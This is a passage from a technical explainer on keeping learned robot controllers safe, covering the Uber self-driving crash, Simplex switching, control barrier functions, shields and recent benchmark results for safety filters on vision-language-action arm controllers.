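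Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the company had an interest in the result. The car was travelling slightly above 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system could avoid or mitigate collisions with pedestrians. However, Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car, and the system either avoided the dummy or greatly reduced the speed of impact. The NTSB concluded more cautiously that the system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

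Uber and Volvo gave two technical reasons for disabling the system. Its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, so the two radars could have misread each other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for which system took priority if both sent braking commands. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo on a priority rule, and from December 2018 both systems ran together. Uber also removed the suppression and reported no increase in false alarms, although it was now testing at no more than 25 mph.

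The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator looking at her phone instead of monitoring the road and the software. It also found that Uber's inadequate safety procedures contributed, and that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it removed a layer of protection. With that system off, the operator was the only safeguard that didn't depend on Uber's software. The software's emergency response relied on the same classifications as its steering, so one perception error delayed both.

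The crash is strong evidence against removing an independent layer, but it doesn't show that a simple one would be enough on a road. The car's twelve ultrasonic sensors had a range of 5 m, and the car covered that distance in a quarter of a second.

### Should the two computers exchange more information?

Uber's worry about false alarms also applies to robots. eWeek's *Nvidia’s New ‘Halos’ System Aims to Make Robots Safer Around Humans* (2026) says that a conventional factory robot shuts down completely when a person gets too close, which is safe but makes it hard for people and robots to work together. Nvidia's Amit Goel wants the safety and task computers to exchange much more context. Samuel Reeves, chief executive of the robot-control company Fort Robotics, told the Wall Street Journal, in the article carried by Mint, that a robot should receive data on a person's location and pose that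 is reliable enough for safety decisions.

In its June 2026 announcement of Halos for Robotics, Nvidia describes an autonomous forklift that often stops while loading a trailer because its sensors mistake the cargo and walls for obstacles. Cameras in the building check whether anyone is in the loading area. If nobody is there and the forklift is inside the trailer, the system switches off the forklift's onboard protection. It switches the protection back on when a worker enters, or when steam or poor lighting makes the camera images unreliable.

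The objection is that this exchange makes the safety stop depend on the systems it should protect against. Suppose the cameras and the onboard sensors each miss one person in a thousand, and their misses are independent. If either can stop the forklift, both will miss only one person in a million. But if the cameras can switch off the onboard protection, the onboard sensors can't help when the cameras miss someone, so the combination misses one person in a thousand, the same as the cameras alone.

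Nvidia makes the final decision on a separate part of the chip with its own power, clock and connections. This guards against many shared hardware failures. But AI software on the main part still supplies the information about where people are, so an error in that software can lead to a wrong decision even if the separate part works perfectly.

Extra complexity also reduces reliability. David Brandt, the technology chief of Universal Robots, makes this point about humanoids in general in *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit*, where he writes that the reliability of a system is the product of the reliabilities of its parts. If a stop needed twenty parts that each worked 99.9% of the time, it would work only 98% of the time.

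The example robot's safety controller and the network can exchange some messages without weakening the interlock. The controller can send its current speed limit to the network, which can then slow the robot before it triggers a stop. The network can also request a stop or a lower limit, since a mistaken request at worst causes a false stop. Messages that relax the protection, such as "the area is clear", are dangerous. Refusing all of them would keep the interlock independent, but on a crowded pavement the robot would still spend much of its time stopped.

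## How do safety filters correct a learned controller while it runs?

A safety filter is software between the learned controller and the motors. It checks each command, lets safe ones through and changes or replaces those that would lead to a collision. The controller can then keep running in many situations where an interlock would stop the robot. The interlock stays in place in case the filter fails.

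Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) write in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that a filter must keep the machine within its safety limits and otherwise stay as close as possible to the main controller's commands. The filter's designer doesn't need to know how that controller works, so engineers can retrain the network without repeating the safety proof. Hobbs and colleagues also caution that a filter adds confidence but doesn't make up for a main controller that nobody has reason to trust.

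### The Simplex design

Simplex, a design from the 1990s, pairs an unverified controller with a simple backup controller that engineers have verified. On the example robot, the network would be the unverified controller and the backup could just brake. A decision module checks the robot's state at fixed intervals and hands control to the backup when a switching condition becomes true.

The switching condition has to become true well before a collision. If the example robot is half a metre from a wall and driving towards it at 1.5 m/s, it can't brake in time, because it needs 0.75 m to stop. A state is recoverable if the backup controller, starting from that state, can keep the robot safe from then on. If the switching condition is false at one check, the robot must stay in recoverable states until the next check, whatever the unverified controller commands.

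If this holds and the robot starts in a recoverable state, it stays in recoverable states while the network controls it, and the backup always takes over in time. The argument applies to any network, even one that outputs random numbers.

Ignoring response times, the example robot's braking backup can stop it in time from a speed *v* if the obstacle is at least *v*²/3 away, which is 33 cm at 1 m/s. The decision module has to switch to the backup earlier, because the network could command full acceleration until the next check 0.05 s later. The robot would then travel 5 cm, reach 1.075 m/s and need another 39 cm to stop, so the module has to switch when the obstacle is about 44 cm away. If the checks were half a second apart, the robot could reach its top speed between them, and the switching distance would rise to 1.42 m.

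A filter that switches to the backup controller only when it predicts that the network will cause a collision can switch too late. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which the unverified controller moves a system from its starting state into a second state that is still safe, but from which both controllers lead to a collision. A one-step prediction contains no collision, so the filter allows the move. A longer prediction fails in the same way if the path to the collision is longer than the prediction. In simulations of vehicles and aircraft, systems using two common prediction methods broke the safety limits in some runs.

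Switching to the backup at the edge of the recoverable states is safe, but it can interrupt the network unnecessarily. For example, a backup that can only brake has to take over while there is still room to stop, even if the network is about to steer around a lamp post. A backup that could also steer would let the network drive closer to the post, but engineers would have more to verify.

Miller and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the switch, with a large penalty for safety violations. This often increased the use of the unverified controller by more than 50% and caused no violations in their tests. However, their proof applies to the best possible switching policy, which ordinary training isn't guaranteed to find.

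### A proof for a robot with blind spots

The decision module needs the robot's distance from obstacles, which is difficult to measure if the sensors leave gaps. Phan, Yang and colleagues proved in *Collision Avoidance for Mobile Robots with Limited Sensing and Limited Information* (2015) that a robot can avoid collisions despite such gaps if the obstacles have suitable shapes.

The robot has eight distance sensors that each see only 10°, so 280° of its surroundings are unseen. The sensors have a range of 80 cm, the robot drives at up to 28 cm/s, and the decision module checks the readings every 0.5 s. The proof allows the unverified controller to drive in any direction at any moment, so by the next check the robot could be anywhere within 28 × 0.5 = 14 cm of its current position. The backup controller stops the robot, so the decision module only has to make sure that no obstacle is in this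 14 cm safety disk.

An obstacle could enter the disk undetected through one of the eight 35° gaps. If nothing were known about the obstacles, no proof would be possible, because even a thin pole could be hidden in a gap. Phan and colleagues therefore assume that obstacles have flat sides of a minimum length and corners no sharper than a known angle (70° in their tests).

Two neighbouring sensors and the gap between them form a wedge of 10° + 35° + 10° = 55°. If a 70° corner points at the robot through the gap, its sides must cross the sensors' cones because the corner is wider than the wedge. As the tip approaches the robot, at least one of those crossings must also get closer, so the decision module has a shrinking distance to measure. A corner of 55° or less could touch the robot while its sides ran along the outer edges of the wedge. The sensor readings could then be as long as those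 from a harmless object farther away.

The calculation uses the fact that all points from which a line segment appears under the same angle lie on circular arcs through its ends. If two sensors detect an obstacle at points A and B, the tip of a corner of at least 70° can only be in the area enclosed by such arcs. The decision module checks whether this area touches the safety disk for each of the eight pairs of neighbouring sensors.

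The paper's equations also give the minimum length of an obstacle's sides, about 62 cm for this robot. If two neighbouring sensors both read more than this, no permitted corner between them can reach the disk. But if both read 61 cm, the robot has to stop, whether they have detected a flat wall about 54 cm away or the two sides of a corner whose tip is less than 14 cm away.

Phan and colleagues call their condition tight because, in both of their test scenarios, the robot kept driving until the obstacle was about to enter the disk. But they had chosen the worst positions for the obstacles. In front of a flat wall, the robot would stop almost four times as far away as the disk requires.

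The proof assumes that the robot stops instantly, is a single point, and takes no time to compute or switch controllers. It also assumes that obstacles don't move, and that when two neighbouring sensors both detect something, it is the same obstacle. Phan and colleagues say they could remove the assumptions about stopping, size and delays, but left the robot's shape and braking to future work. They also say an extension could guarantee that the robot never collides while it is moving, if obstacles move no faster than a known speed. They tested the method only in a simulator, so the tests don't show how well it works when echoes are missing.

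The assumptions about shape suit warehouse shelves, the researchers' example, but not people. A leg 10 cm thick could stand undetected in a gap with its centre 17 cm from the robot. Its nearest side would be 12 cm away, inside the safety disk.

The method would also be difficult to use on the example robot. The robot's wider sonar cones make the wedge 75°, so the method could still handle the 90° corners of ordinary boxes. But at full speed the disk would have to include the braking distance, growing to about 0.83 m. The same equations would then require walls about 4.5 m long, while the sonars reach only 4 m.

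### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, the backup controller stays in control until somebody re-enables the main one. A delivery robot that worked this way might need a person to do so every time the backup took over to avoid a lamp post. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2020), Phan, Grosu and colleagues describe how to return control to a neural network automatically.

A small simulated rover had 32 distance sensors, a top speed of 0.8 m/s and braking of 1.6 m/s². The decision module simulates the network's command for one time step of 0.1 s and rejects it if the nearest obstacle would then be closer than the braking distance plus 21 cm. The 21 cm consists of a 20 cm safety margin and 1 cm to allow for obstacles that stick out between two sensors. At top speed, the minimum distance is 41 cm.

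The backup controller takes over at 41 cm, but the network regains control only when the nearest reading is at least 81 cm. If both limits were 41 cm, the two controllers could alternate many times a second. The extra 40 cm is the distance the rover covers in five time steps at full speed. If the backup controller only braked, the rover would stay too close to the obstacle for the network to regain control. It therefore stops the rover, picks a random free heading, turns and drives until the network can take over again.

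While the backup drives, the network keeps producing commands that the motors ignore. A training program simulates what each command would have done and penalises the network for those that would have made a collision unavoidable. In 10,000 simulated trips, the backup took over in 456, and training made about 71,000 adjustments to the network. Afterwards, the network issued a command that would make a collision unavoidable in 8 of 1,000 test trips, down from 100, and reached its target in 970, up from 865. The obstacles stood in the same places in training and testing, so these results give little evidence of how the network would perform on unfamiliar streets.

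A second experiment shows that a network trained with a filter in place may depend on it completely. The researchers trained networks to balance a simulated pendulum. In one version, the filter replaced each unrecoverable command, and the network learned only from the replacement. These networks never learned which of their own commands were dangerous, and they gave an unrecoverable command in every one of 1,000 test runs. Networks that received a penalty for such commands gave none.

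*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) is a programming language for robots with built-in support for switching between an unverified controller and a safe one, in both directions. The programmer specifies both controllers and a safety requirement, and the compiler generates the decision module, which chooses between them. The unverified controller can resume only after the safe one has brought the robot well inside the safe region.

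SOTER also lets programmers divide a robot's software into several protected modules, which is easier than writing one backup for the whole system. On a surveillance drone, one module ensured that the planned route avoided obstacles, another kept the drone close to that route, and a third made it land before the battery ran out. Desai and colleagues report that the software kept the drone safe in tests on real drones and in simulation, where they also inserted faults into the unverified controllers. But they assumed that there was no wind, that all obstacles were fixed and known in advance, and that the drone's estimate of its position was accurate within known limits. A pavement robot would have to avoid moving obstacles that it has not encountered before.

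### Control barrier functions

A switch can only choose between the network's command and the backup's. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections by limiting how quickly the robot may use up its safety margin, *h*. The margin is positive in safe states, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. A common form of the condition is

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

where *γ* is a positive constant. A large margin may shrink quickly, a small one only slowly, and a margin of zero may not shrink at all. If *h* shrinks as fast as the condition allows, it falls exponentially and never quite reaches zero.

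The filter looks for the command *u* that satisfies this condition and is closest to the network's command *u*ₙ, usually by minimising ‖*u* − *u*ₙ‖². For many robots, the condition is linear in the command, so the computer solves only a small, standard optimisation problem at each step.

Suppose the example robot has to stay at least 0.5 m from a fixed obstacle. The margin is then *h* = *d* − 0.5, where *d* is the distance in metres. If the robot drives straight at the obstacle, the margin shrinks at the robot's speed *v*, so the condition becomes

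*v* ≤ *γ*(*d* − 0.5)

With *γ* = 1 per second, the permitted speed in metres per second is simply the distance minus 0.5:

| Distance to the obstacle | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 2 m or more | 1.5 m/s (top speed) |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 |

At 1 m from an obstacle straight ahead, the filter would reduce a command of 1.2 m/s to 0.5 m/s but leave a command of 0.3 m/s unchanged. If the obstacle were 60° to one side of the robot's path, the distance would shrink at half the robot's speed, so the filter would allow up to 1 m/s. The robot can therefore drive past obstacles that would trigger a stop under a simple distance threshold.

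A higher *γ* would let the robot drive fast for longer, but the robot may not be able to brake hard enough to follow the limit. When *v* = *γh*, the required braking is *γv*. At 1.5 m/s and *γ* = 1, this is 1.5 m/s², which is the robot's maximum braking. With *γ* = 2, the robot would need 3 m/s².

The guarantee therefore fails as soon as *γ* exceeds 1, although the robot doesn't necessarily hit an obstacle. With *γ* = 2, the filter lets it drive at full speed until it is 1.25 m from the obstacle. If it then brakes as hard as it can, it exceeds the speed limit on the way but still stops at 0.5 m. With *γ* = 3, braking starts at 1 m and the robot stops 0.25 m from the obstacle, which is half the margin.

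Hobbs and colleagues require that the motors can always deliver at least one command that satisfies the condition. A margin that includes the braking distance meets this requirement:

*h* = *d* − 0.5 − *v*²/3

The filter then limits the acceleration. Under full braking, the braking distance shrinks as fast as the distance to the obstacle, so *h* stays constant and the condition holds for any *γ*. At 1 m from the obstacle, this filter can stop the robot in time from speeds of up to 1.22 m/s, while the simpler filter allowed 0.5 m/s.

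Both versions treat the obstacle as fixed. To account for a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the simpler filter with *γ* = 1 has to limit the speed to *d* − 2.1. The robot can then drive at full speed only if the person is at least 3.6 m away, and must stop at 2.1 m. If the person comes closer than that, the robot has to reverse to satisfy the condition. If a wall blocks its way, the filter has no valid command and needs a fallback, such as braking to a standstill.

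Finding a suitable *h* is much harder for an arm or a legged robot than for a cart moving in a straight line. An arm's elbow can hit someone while its hand moves safely away, and each joint has its own limits. Hobbs and colleagues consider finding *h* the main difficulty of the method. A cautious *h* is easier to find, but may prohibit many safe movements.

### Reachability, prediction and shields

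Reachability analysis computes where the robot could end up, or from which states it can no longer avoid a collision. It requires a model of how the robot moves, the limits of its motors, and the worst disturbances or human movements to allow for. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, for example, can calculate how close the robot would come to an obstacle from each state, even if it steered and braked perfectly. The filter intervenes before the robot enters a state from which no command could prevent a collision. A table of these results with 100 values for each of the example robot's two position coordinates, heading and speed would have 100 million entries. An arm with six joints has six angles and six speeds, so its table would have 10²⁴ entries. Engineers therefore often compute a simpler region that certainly contains every reachable state, although this can cause unnecessary interventions.

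A predictive filter does the calculation while the robot drives, using a model of the robot, a map of the obstacles and a backup manoeuvre that ends in a safe state. At each step, it simulates the network's command followed by the backup manoeuvre, and accepts the command only if the whole movement avoids collisions. For example, the example robot might be driving at 1.2 m/s, 0.6 m from a wall, when the network commands it to keep that speed. After one step, 0.54 m would remain and the robot would need 0.48 m to brake, so the filter accepts. A tenth of a second later, the same command would leave only 0.42 m, so the filter rejects it and the robot brakes. Other predictive filters search for a safe plan that changes the network's command as little as possible. If the filter finds no new safe plan, it can carry out the last one that passed the check, so even an unverified program can generate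 the backup manoeuvres. Hobbs and colleagues warn that predictions can become more sensitive to noise as they get longer.

Shields are filters for robots that choose from a fixed set of actions, such as "forward", "left", "right" and "stop". *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes how a program computes a shield from a safety rule and a model of the surroundings. The program treats the task as a game in which the surroundings make the worst possible moves, and finds the actions after which the robot can always avoid breaking the rule. The shield either offers the network only these actions or replaces an unsafe choice afterwards. If no action is completely safe, a probabilistic shield can block those whose chance of staying safe is too low. The number of situations to analyse grows quickly with the number of people nearby. A square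 20 m wide, divided into 50 cm cells, has 1,600 cells, which gives 2.6 million combinations of positions for the robot and one person, and 4.1 billion for the robot and two people. The paper also describes a method that analyses only the next few steps while the robot is running, but it can't guarantee an answer in time, so it suits robots that can safely wait.

Many learned controllers output continuous speeds or joint angles, so a shield doesn't apply directly. An engineer could round the commands to a few permitted values, but the robot would move less smoothly. In continuous environments, no general algorithm can compute a filter that blocks only the commands it must, so practical filters have to block more commands than necessary or use a simplified model.

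### Switching or smooth correction

Suppose the example robot approaches a lamp post at full speed and has to stay 0.5 m away. A Simplex switch lets it continue until it is about 1.25 m from the post, then brakes hard. The simpler barrier filter with *γ* = 1 starts slowing it at 2 m. Getting from 2 m to 0.6 m takes the robot about 2.7 s with the filter and 1.1 s with the switch, but the filter's gradual slowing is less likely to surprise a person walking behind the robot or to shift its load.

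Switching can also make the robot jerk back and forth if it stays near the boundary. Each time the backup makes the state safe again, the network takes over and drives the robot back to the boundary. This jerking wears out the motors and brakes. Separate limits for taking and returning control, such as the rover's 41 and 81 cm, reduce the jerking but leave the backup in control for longer.

A smooth filter can leave the robot stuck in front of the lamp post if the network keeps commanding "forward" and the filter keeps reducing the speed to zero. A potential field can trap the robot in a similar way. The network has to learn to choose another route, or a planner has to detect that the robot isn't making progress. A switching design can give this task to the backup controller, as the rover does.

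Switching is easier to verify. For the example robot, engineers would have to check a braking routine and a comparison between two distances. For a barrier filter, they would also have to check the choice of *h* and the program that solves the optimisation problem twenty times a second. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the first ASTM standard for such filters on unmanned aircraft used the Simplex design, and its second edition allowed other types.

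The two approaches can work together. *LEAP-CBF* (So, Yu and Fan, 2026) combines a barrier filter with a switch to a fallback controller, which takes over when the filter has no valid command or the safety margin becomes too small. On the example robot, a barrier filter could handle ordinary encounters, with a switch to full braking as a backup. The interlock should remain separate from both, because a filter that has frozen can't correct the robot's commands.

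Any filter can also intervene too often. The developers of a system that keeps F-16 fighter jets from hitting the ground ranked their requirements as "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions", in that order. Based on tests of when pilots would pull up, they didn't consider an intervention a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 s before the last possible moment. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot expected pilots to turn the system off after a single false intervention. In May 2016, the system recovered a jet whose student pilot had lost consciousness. A delivery robot can't use the same 1.5 s limit, because it may frighten pedestrians long before a collision becomes unavoidable.

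### When the model is wrong

All these guarantees hold only if the filter has an accurate model of the robot and knows where the obstacles are. Suppose wet leaves halve the example robot's braking to 0.75 m/s², so that it needs 1.5 m to stop from full speed. With a switch that brakes 1.25 m from the lamp post, the robot would hit the post at about 0.6 m/s, even though the software had followed its rule exactly. The barrier filter with *γ* = 1 would have an equally wrong model, but its more cautious speed limit would start slowing the robot at 2 m, which happens to leave enough room for it to stop 0.5 m from the post.

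A designer can build in a safety margin by assuming weaker brakes or stronger disturbances than expected. If the real disturbances exceed the assumed ones, the guarantee no longer applies. In a simulation by So and colleagues, short, strong pushes exceeded the assumed limit and caused collisions. Their own filter instead assumes a limit on the total effort of all disturbances, so it can tolerate a brief hard push but not an unlimited series of them. A neural network estimates the effort needed to cause a collision. The proof covers only the exact value, not the network's estimate, which the researchers checked by experiment.

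A filter can sometimes detect that its model is wrong by comparing predictions with measurements. For example, if the robot slows less than expected when it brakes, the filter can lower its estimate of braking strength from then on and reduce the speed limit. This error can be detected only when the robot brakes, so it helps to test the brakes briefly at the start of a trip and again when the surface changes.

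Errors in the reported position of an obstacle are harder to detect. If the sensors place a lamp post 30 cm too far away, the barrier filter lets the robot come within 20 cm of it instead of the intended 50 cm. A larger margin can compensate if the designer knows how large the error may be, but no margin helps if a person is missing from the map because their coat absorbed the sonar pulse. If a learned vision system supplies the map, the filter's guarantee also depends on that system.

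## How well do safety filters work on today's learned controllers?

In tests from late 2025 and 2026, safety filters prevented most, but far from all, of the collisions that learned controllers would otherwise have caused. Nearly all of these tests involved robot arms handling household objects. The filters mostly use barrier functions, and several rely on a learned vision system to find obstacles, so their proofs cover only part of what determines whether the arm hits something.

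### A filter for a vision-language-action model

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, describe a filter called AEGIS that works with an existing vision-language-action model without retraining it. Before the arm moves, AEGIS locates one obstacle in four steps:

1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image, and names the object most likely to get in the way, such as "red milk carton".
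2. An object detector finds that object in the image.
3. Depth cameras measure points on the object's surface, and the software discards the outlying 20% as probable errors.
4. The software fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the remaining points.

A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper. While the arm moves, a barrier function keeps the two ellipsoids apart, which takes about 0.4 ms of computing per command. Hu and colleagues set *γ* to 10 per second, so the gripper can approach at 20 cm/s until the ellipsoids are 2 cm apart.

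The proof shows that the gripper won't hit the obstacle if the vision system picks the right object and the ellipsoids completely enclose both bodies. It doesn't cover the rest of the arm or a second obstacle.

To test the filter, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO from LIBERO, an existing set of simulated tasks in which objects rarely get in the arm's way. SafeLIBERO adds an obstacle to 16 tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Each task has two versions, one with the obstacle near the target object and one with it in the arm's path, which gives 32 scenes. Each scene has 50 episodes with the objects in different positions, for 1,600 episodes in total. A collision doesn't end the episode, so the arm can knock over a bottle and still complete its task.

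The learned controller was π0.5, a successor to π0. Hu and colleagues tested it both with and without rotation of the gripper:

| Controller | Episodes without a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, no rotation | 18.7% | 50.9% |
| π0.5 with AEGIS, no rotation | 77.9% | 68.1% |
| π0.5, with rotation | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| π0.5 with AEGIS, with rotation | 68.9% | 67.5% |

The arm completed more tasks with the filter because it no longer knocked over obstacles that then blocked its target. Long tasks, such as putting two objects in a basket one after the other, were the exception. With rotation, the completion rate on these tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

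Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to vision errors, and some to parts of the arm that the filter doesn't guard. A later experiment suggests that vision errors matter less than they thought. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) tested a similar gripper-only filter on all 1,600 episodes. The robot collided in 31.3% of episodes when the filter used camera images, and in 21.9% when it received the obstacle's exact position and shape from the simulator. Guarding the wrist and forearm as well reduced this to 14.4%.

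Agarwal and Raghunathan also reran AEGIS, using a different vision-language model to name the obstacles, and measured collisions in 30.8% of episodes. Hu and colleagues found almost the same rate, 31.1%, with rotation, so the result seems reliable, at least in this simulator. Hu and colleagues also tried AEGIS on a real Franka arm in two tasks, but they present that comparison as a video, without collision counts.

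### Correcting a whole sequence of actions

AEGIS corrects one command at a time and can't take later commands into account. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) builds the safety condition into the process that generates the commands. π0.5 starts with random numbers and turns them into a sequence of ten actions in ten steps. After each step, the method calculates the path the gripper would take if the arm carried out the current draft of the actions. If any part of the path breaks the barrier condition, the method makes the smallest change to the draft that fixes it. The network then continues from the corrected draft, so it can adapt the remaining actions.

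At 20 actions a second, this extends the check half a second ahead, so the arm can start moving around an obstacle early instead of swerving sharply when close to it.

English and colleagues report that the method avoided collisions in 82.81% of SafeLIBERO episodes and completed 81.62% of tasks, compared with 77.85% and 68.13% for AEGIS. The biggest difference was in long tasks, where the method completed 76.75% and AEGIS completed 43.75%. The method's episodes took longer, averaging about 300 steps compared with 262 for AEGIS.

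English and colleagues gave their method exact obstacle positions from the simulator to separate control from vision. Their figures for AEGIS match those in the original paper, where AEGIS had to find the obstacles with cameras, so the comparison is uneven. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's experiment, exact obstacle data alone reduced collisions by about 9 percentage points, nearly twice the 5-point difference between the new method and AEGIS. The new method may be no better than AEGIS at avoiding collisions. Better obstacle data is a less likely explanation for the 33-point gain in long tasks, but only a test with the same data for both methods could confirm the cause.

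The method also guards only the gripper. In one of the 32 scenes, it avoided collisions in 46% of episodes, compared with 78% for AEGIS. English and colleagues suspect that their simplified shapes left too little clearance for some objects.

### Obstacles that move

A filter that locates the obstacle only at the start can't protect anything that moves later, and running a large vision-language model again at every step would take too long. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses information from inside π0.5. The network contains many attention heads, which calculate how strongly different parts of the image should influence the output. One of them concentrates on the object the arm is about to grasp or the place where it will put something down. The filter treats that object as the target and every other object as an obstacle, and a fast image-processing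 network updates their positions at every step.

Park and colleagues added a third level to SafeLIBERO, in which an obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds. Their baseline received the exact obstacle position from the simulator at the start of each episode and never updated it. These are the average collision rates over the four groups of tasks, each with 200 episodes per level:

| Obstacle | No filter | Position fixed at the start | Attention filter |
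|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 82% | 21% | 27% |
| Moving | 76% | 71% | 27% |

The fixed filter was almost useless with moving obstacles, while the attention filter worked as well as it did with stationary ones. However, the attention filter was somewhat worse than the fixed filter when obstacles were stationary. In one group of long tasks with a stationary obstacle, its collision rate was 39.5%, compared with 14% for the fixed filter.

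The attention filter is also not fully independent of the network it is supposed to check, because that network helps determine what counts as an obstacle. If the network mistakenly directs the arm towards somebody's hand, the attention head may mark the hand as the target, and the filter will stop protecting it. When no object clearly stands out, the filter treats everything as an obstacle, which helps if the network is uncertain but not if it is confidently wrong. In 80 long episodes, Park and colleagues found that attention to the correct object was usually weaker early in the episodes that later failed. The filter's information may therefore be least reliable when the network is already making mistakes.

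Agarwal and Raghunathan's own filter uses five ellipsoids to guard the gripper, wrist and forearm, and follows the obstacle by tracking points in the camera image. They ran 624 simulated episodes in each of six conditions, one with a stationary obstacle and five with the obstacle moving at 5 cm/s. The average collision rate was 65.6% without a filter, 35.7% with AEGIS and 27.3% with the new filter. With the new filter, the arm completed about as many tasks as it did without a filter, and the share of tasks it completed without a collision rose from 29.4% to 50.4%.

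In these figures, a collision is counted whenever something moves the obstacle more than 1 mm from where it should be, even if the arm only pushes another object into it. If a collision is counted only when the arm itself touches the obstacle, the rate is 53.9% without a filter and 13.2% with the new one.

The filter updates the obstacle's position every quarter of a second. At 5 cm/s, the obstacle moves only 1.25 cm between updates, but a person walking at 1.6 m/s would move 40 cm. When the two filters can't find a safe command, the one by Park and colleagues stops the arm, while the one by Agarwal and Raghunathan carries out the network's original command, which would be unacceptable near people.

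Agarwal and Raghunathan also tested their filter on a real SO-101, a small tabletop arm, while somebody moved a bottle or box across its path. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task 11 times with the filter and 13 times without. The filter clearly helped, but with so few episodes, the true contact rate with the filter could be from about 4% to 46%.

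### Why corrections can confuse the controller

Most of these networks learned from demonstrations that people recorded without a safety filter. If a filter lifts the arm high over a bottle, the cameras show the table from a height that is rare in the training data, and the network's next commands may be erratic. Engineers call such situations "out of distribution". The filter can still keep the arm away from the bottle but can't guide it back to the task. Hu and colleagues observed this problem with AEGIS. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests with stationary obstacles, episodes that ended with neither a collision nor a completed task rose from 1.5% to 21.9%.

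The example robot could have the same problem. If a filter steered it around a pram and left it facing a hedge, the network's training data might contain few examples of how to continue from such a view.

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, avoid this by changing only the robot's speed. They tested the idea mainly on diffusion policies, networks that generate a sequence of actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Their software turns the sequence into a smooth path and repeatedly checks whether the robot could still stop on that path before a person could reach it, assuming the person moves as fast as the designer considers possible. If not, the robot brakes along the path, then continues from where it stopped once the person has moved away. The network therefore never gets a view from an unfamiliar position, and because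 its inputs don't include speed, slowing down doesn't create an unfamiliar situation either.

Römer and colleagues tested safety filters on a Franka FR3 arm, with 30 attempts for each setting. In one task, the arm sorted blocks while a person took others from the same table. It succeeded in 80% of attempts with path-consistent braking, 43% with a barrier filter and 77% without any filter. Other tasks included taking a block from a hand and putting a fork into a mouth. For the counted feeding attempts, they used a printed face with a hole for the mouth. Across all the tasks, the arm succeeded in 80% of attempts with braking and 79% without a filter.

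The difference was even larger in simulation. Across three tasks with 100 attempts each, the average success rate was 69% with braking, 70% with the same control software but no braking, and 4% with the barrier filter.

The real robot never broke the safety conditions with braking, but broke them in every attempt without a filter. It broke a condition whenever the person could have reached it while it still had too much kinetic energy, even if it didn't hit anyone. For contact with a hand that can move away freely, the limit was 0.265 joules. The proof assumes that a measuring system reports each person's position within a known error, so it doesn't cover a hand that the system misses.

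Braking also can't get the robot around a stationary obstacle. In a SafeLIBERO scene with a bottle in the way, the arm would stop in front of the bottle and never complete its task. This suggests using path-consistent braking for people, who usually move out of the way, and a barrier filter or planner for bottles and lamp posts.

### Hazards without a simple shape

Some hazards are hard to describe with distances. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues had a Franka arm lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. Nobody has a simple formula for when a soft bag will spill, so they trained the filter on camera images that people had labelled "safe" or "failed". One network compresses the images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how the robot's actions will change it. Another uses the latent state to estimate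 how safe each possible action is.

An ordinary classifier's output jumps from "safe" to "failed" at the last moment, so a filter that uses it can't rank actions by safety. Nakamura and colleagues trained a classifier whose output changes gradually. They also trained the safety estimate on the controller's typical actions as well as a backup's cautious ones. The resulting filter can compare 7,600 possible actions in about 10 ms and choose a safe one close to the controller's command.

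The researchers ran 20 trials from each of three starting positions with each method:

| Method | Spilled | Didn't lift the bag | Lifted it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching to a backup | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Latent barrier filter | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter prevented every spill, but only by leaving the bag on the table. The latent filter often guided the arm to a better grip. The average success rate of 80% depends heavily on the choice of starting positions, because the rate was 100% from two of them and 40% from the third, where some corrections again led the controller into unfamiliar situations. Zero spills in 60 trials is compatible with a true spill rate of up to about 5%. Nakamura and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, since the latent state, the predictions and the safety estimate are all learned.

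### Training with the filter

A controller can also learn with the filter in place, so that it becomes familiar with the corrections. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) used a barrier filter during reinforcement learning and also rewarded safer commands. After the filter was removed, a Unitree G1 humanoid robot still avoided obstacles and climbed stairs. The reward is probably important, because in the pendulum experiment by Phan and colleagues, networks that learned only from the filter's replacement commands kept producing dangerous commands.

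Without a filter, the robot needs no extra computation while it moves, and no sudden correction can disturb its balance. But nothing checks the network's commands. The guarantee applied to the filter, and the network has only learned to behave similarly in situations covered in training, so an obstacle with an unusual shape might still cause a collision. Engineers could keep the filter running after training, when it should rarely need to intervene.

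Another approach is to train vision-language-action models on collision-free demonstrations. Agarwal and Raghunathan cite LIBERO-Safety, a 2026 benchmark for physical and semantic safety, as an example. They note that such training works only if the demonstrations include the relevant hazard. A runtime filter, by contrast, can protect an object that someone designates just before the task starts.

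### What a collision rate means

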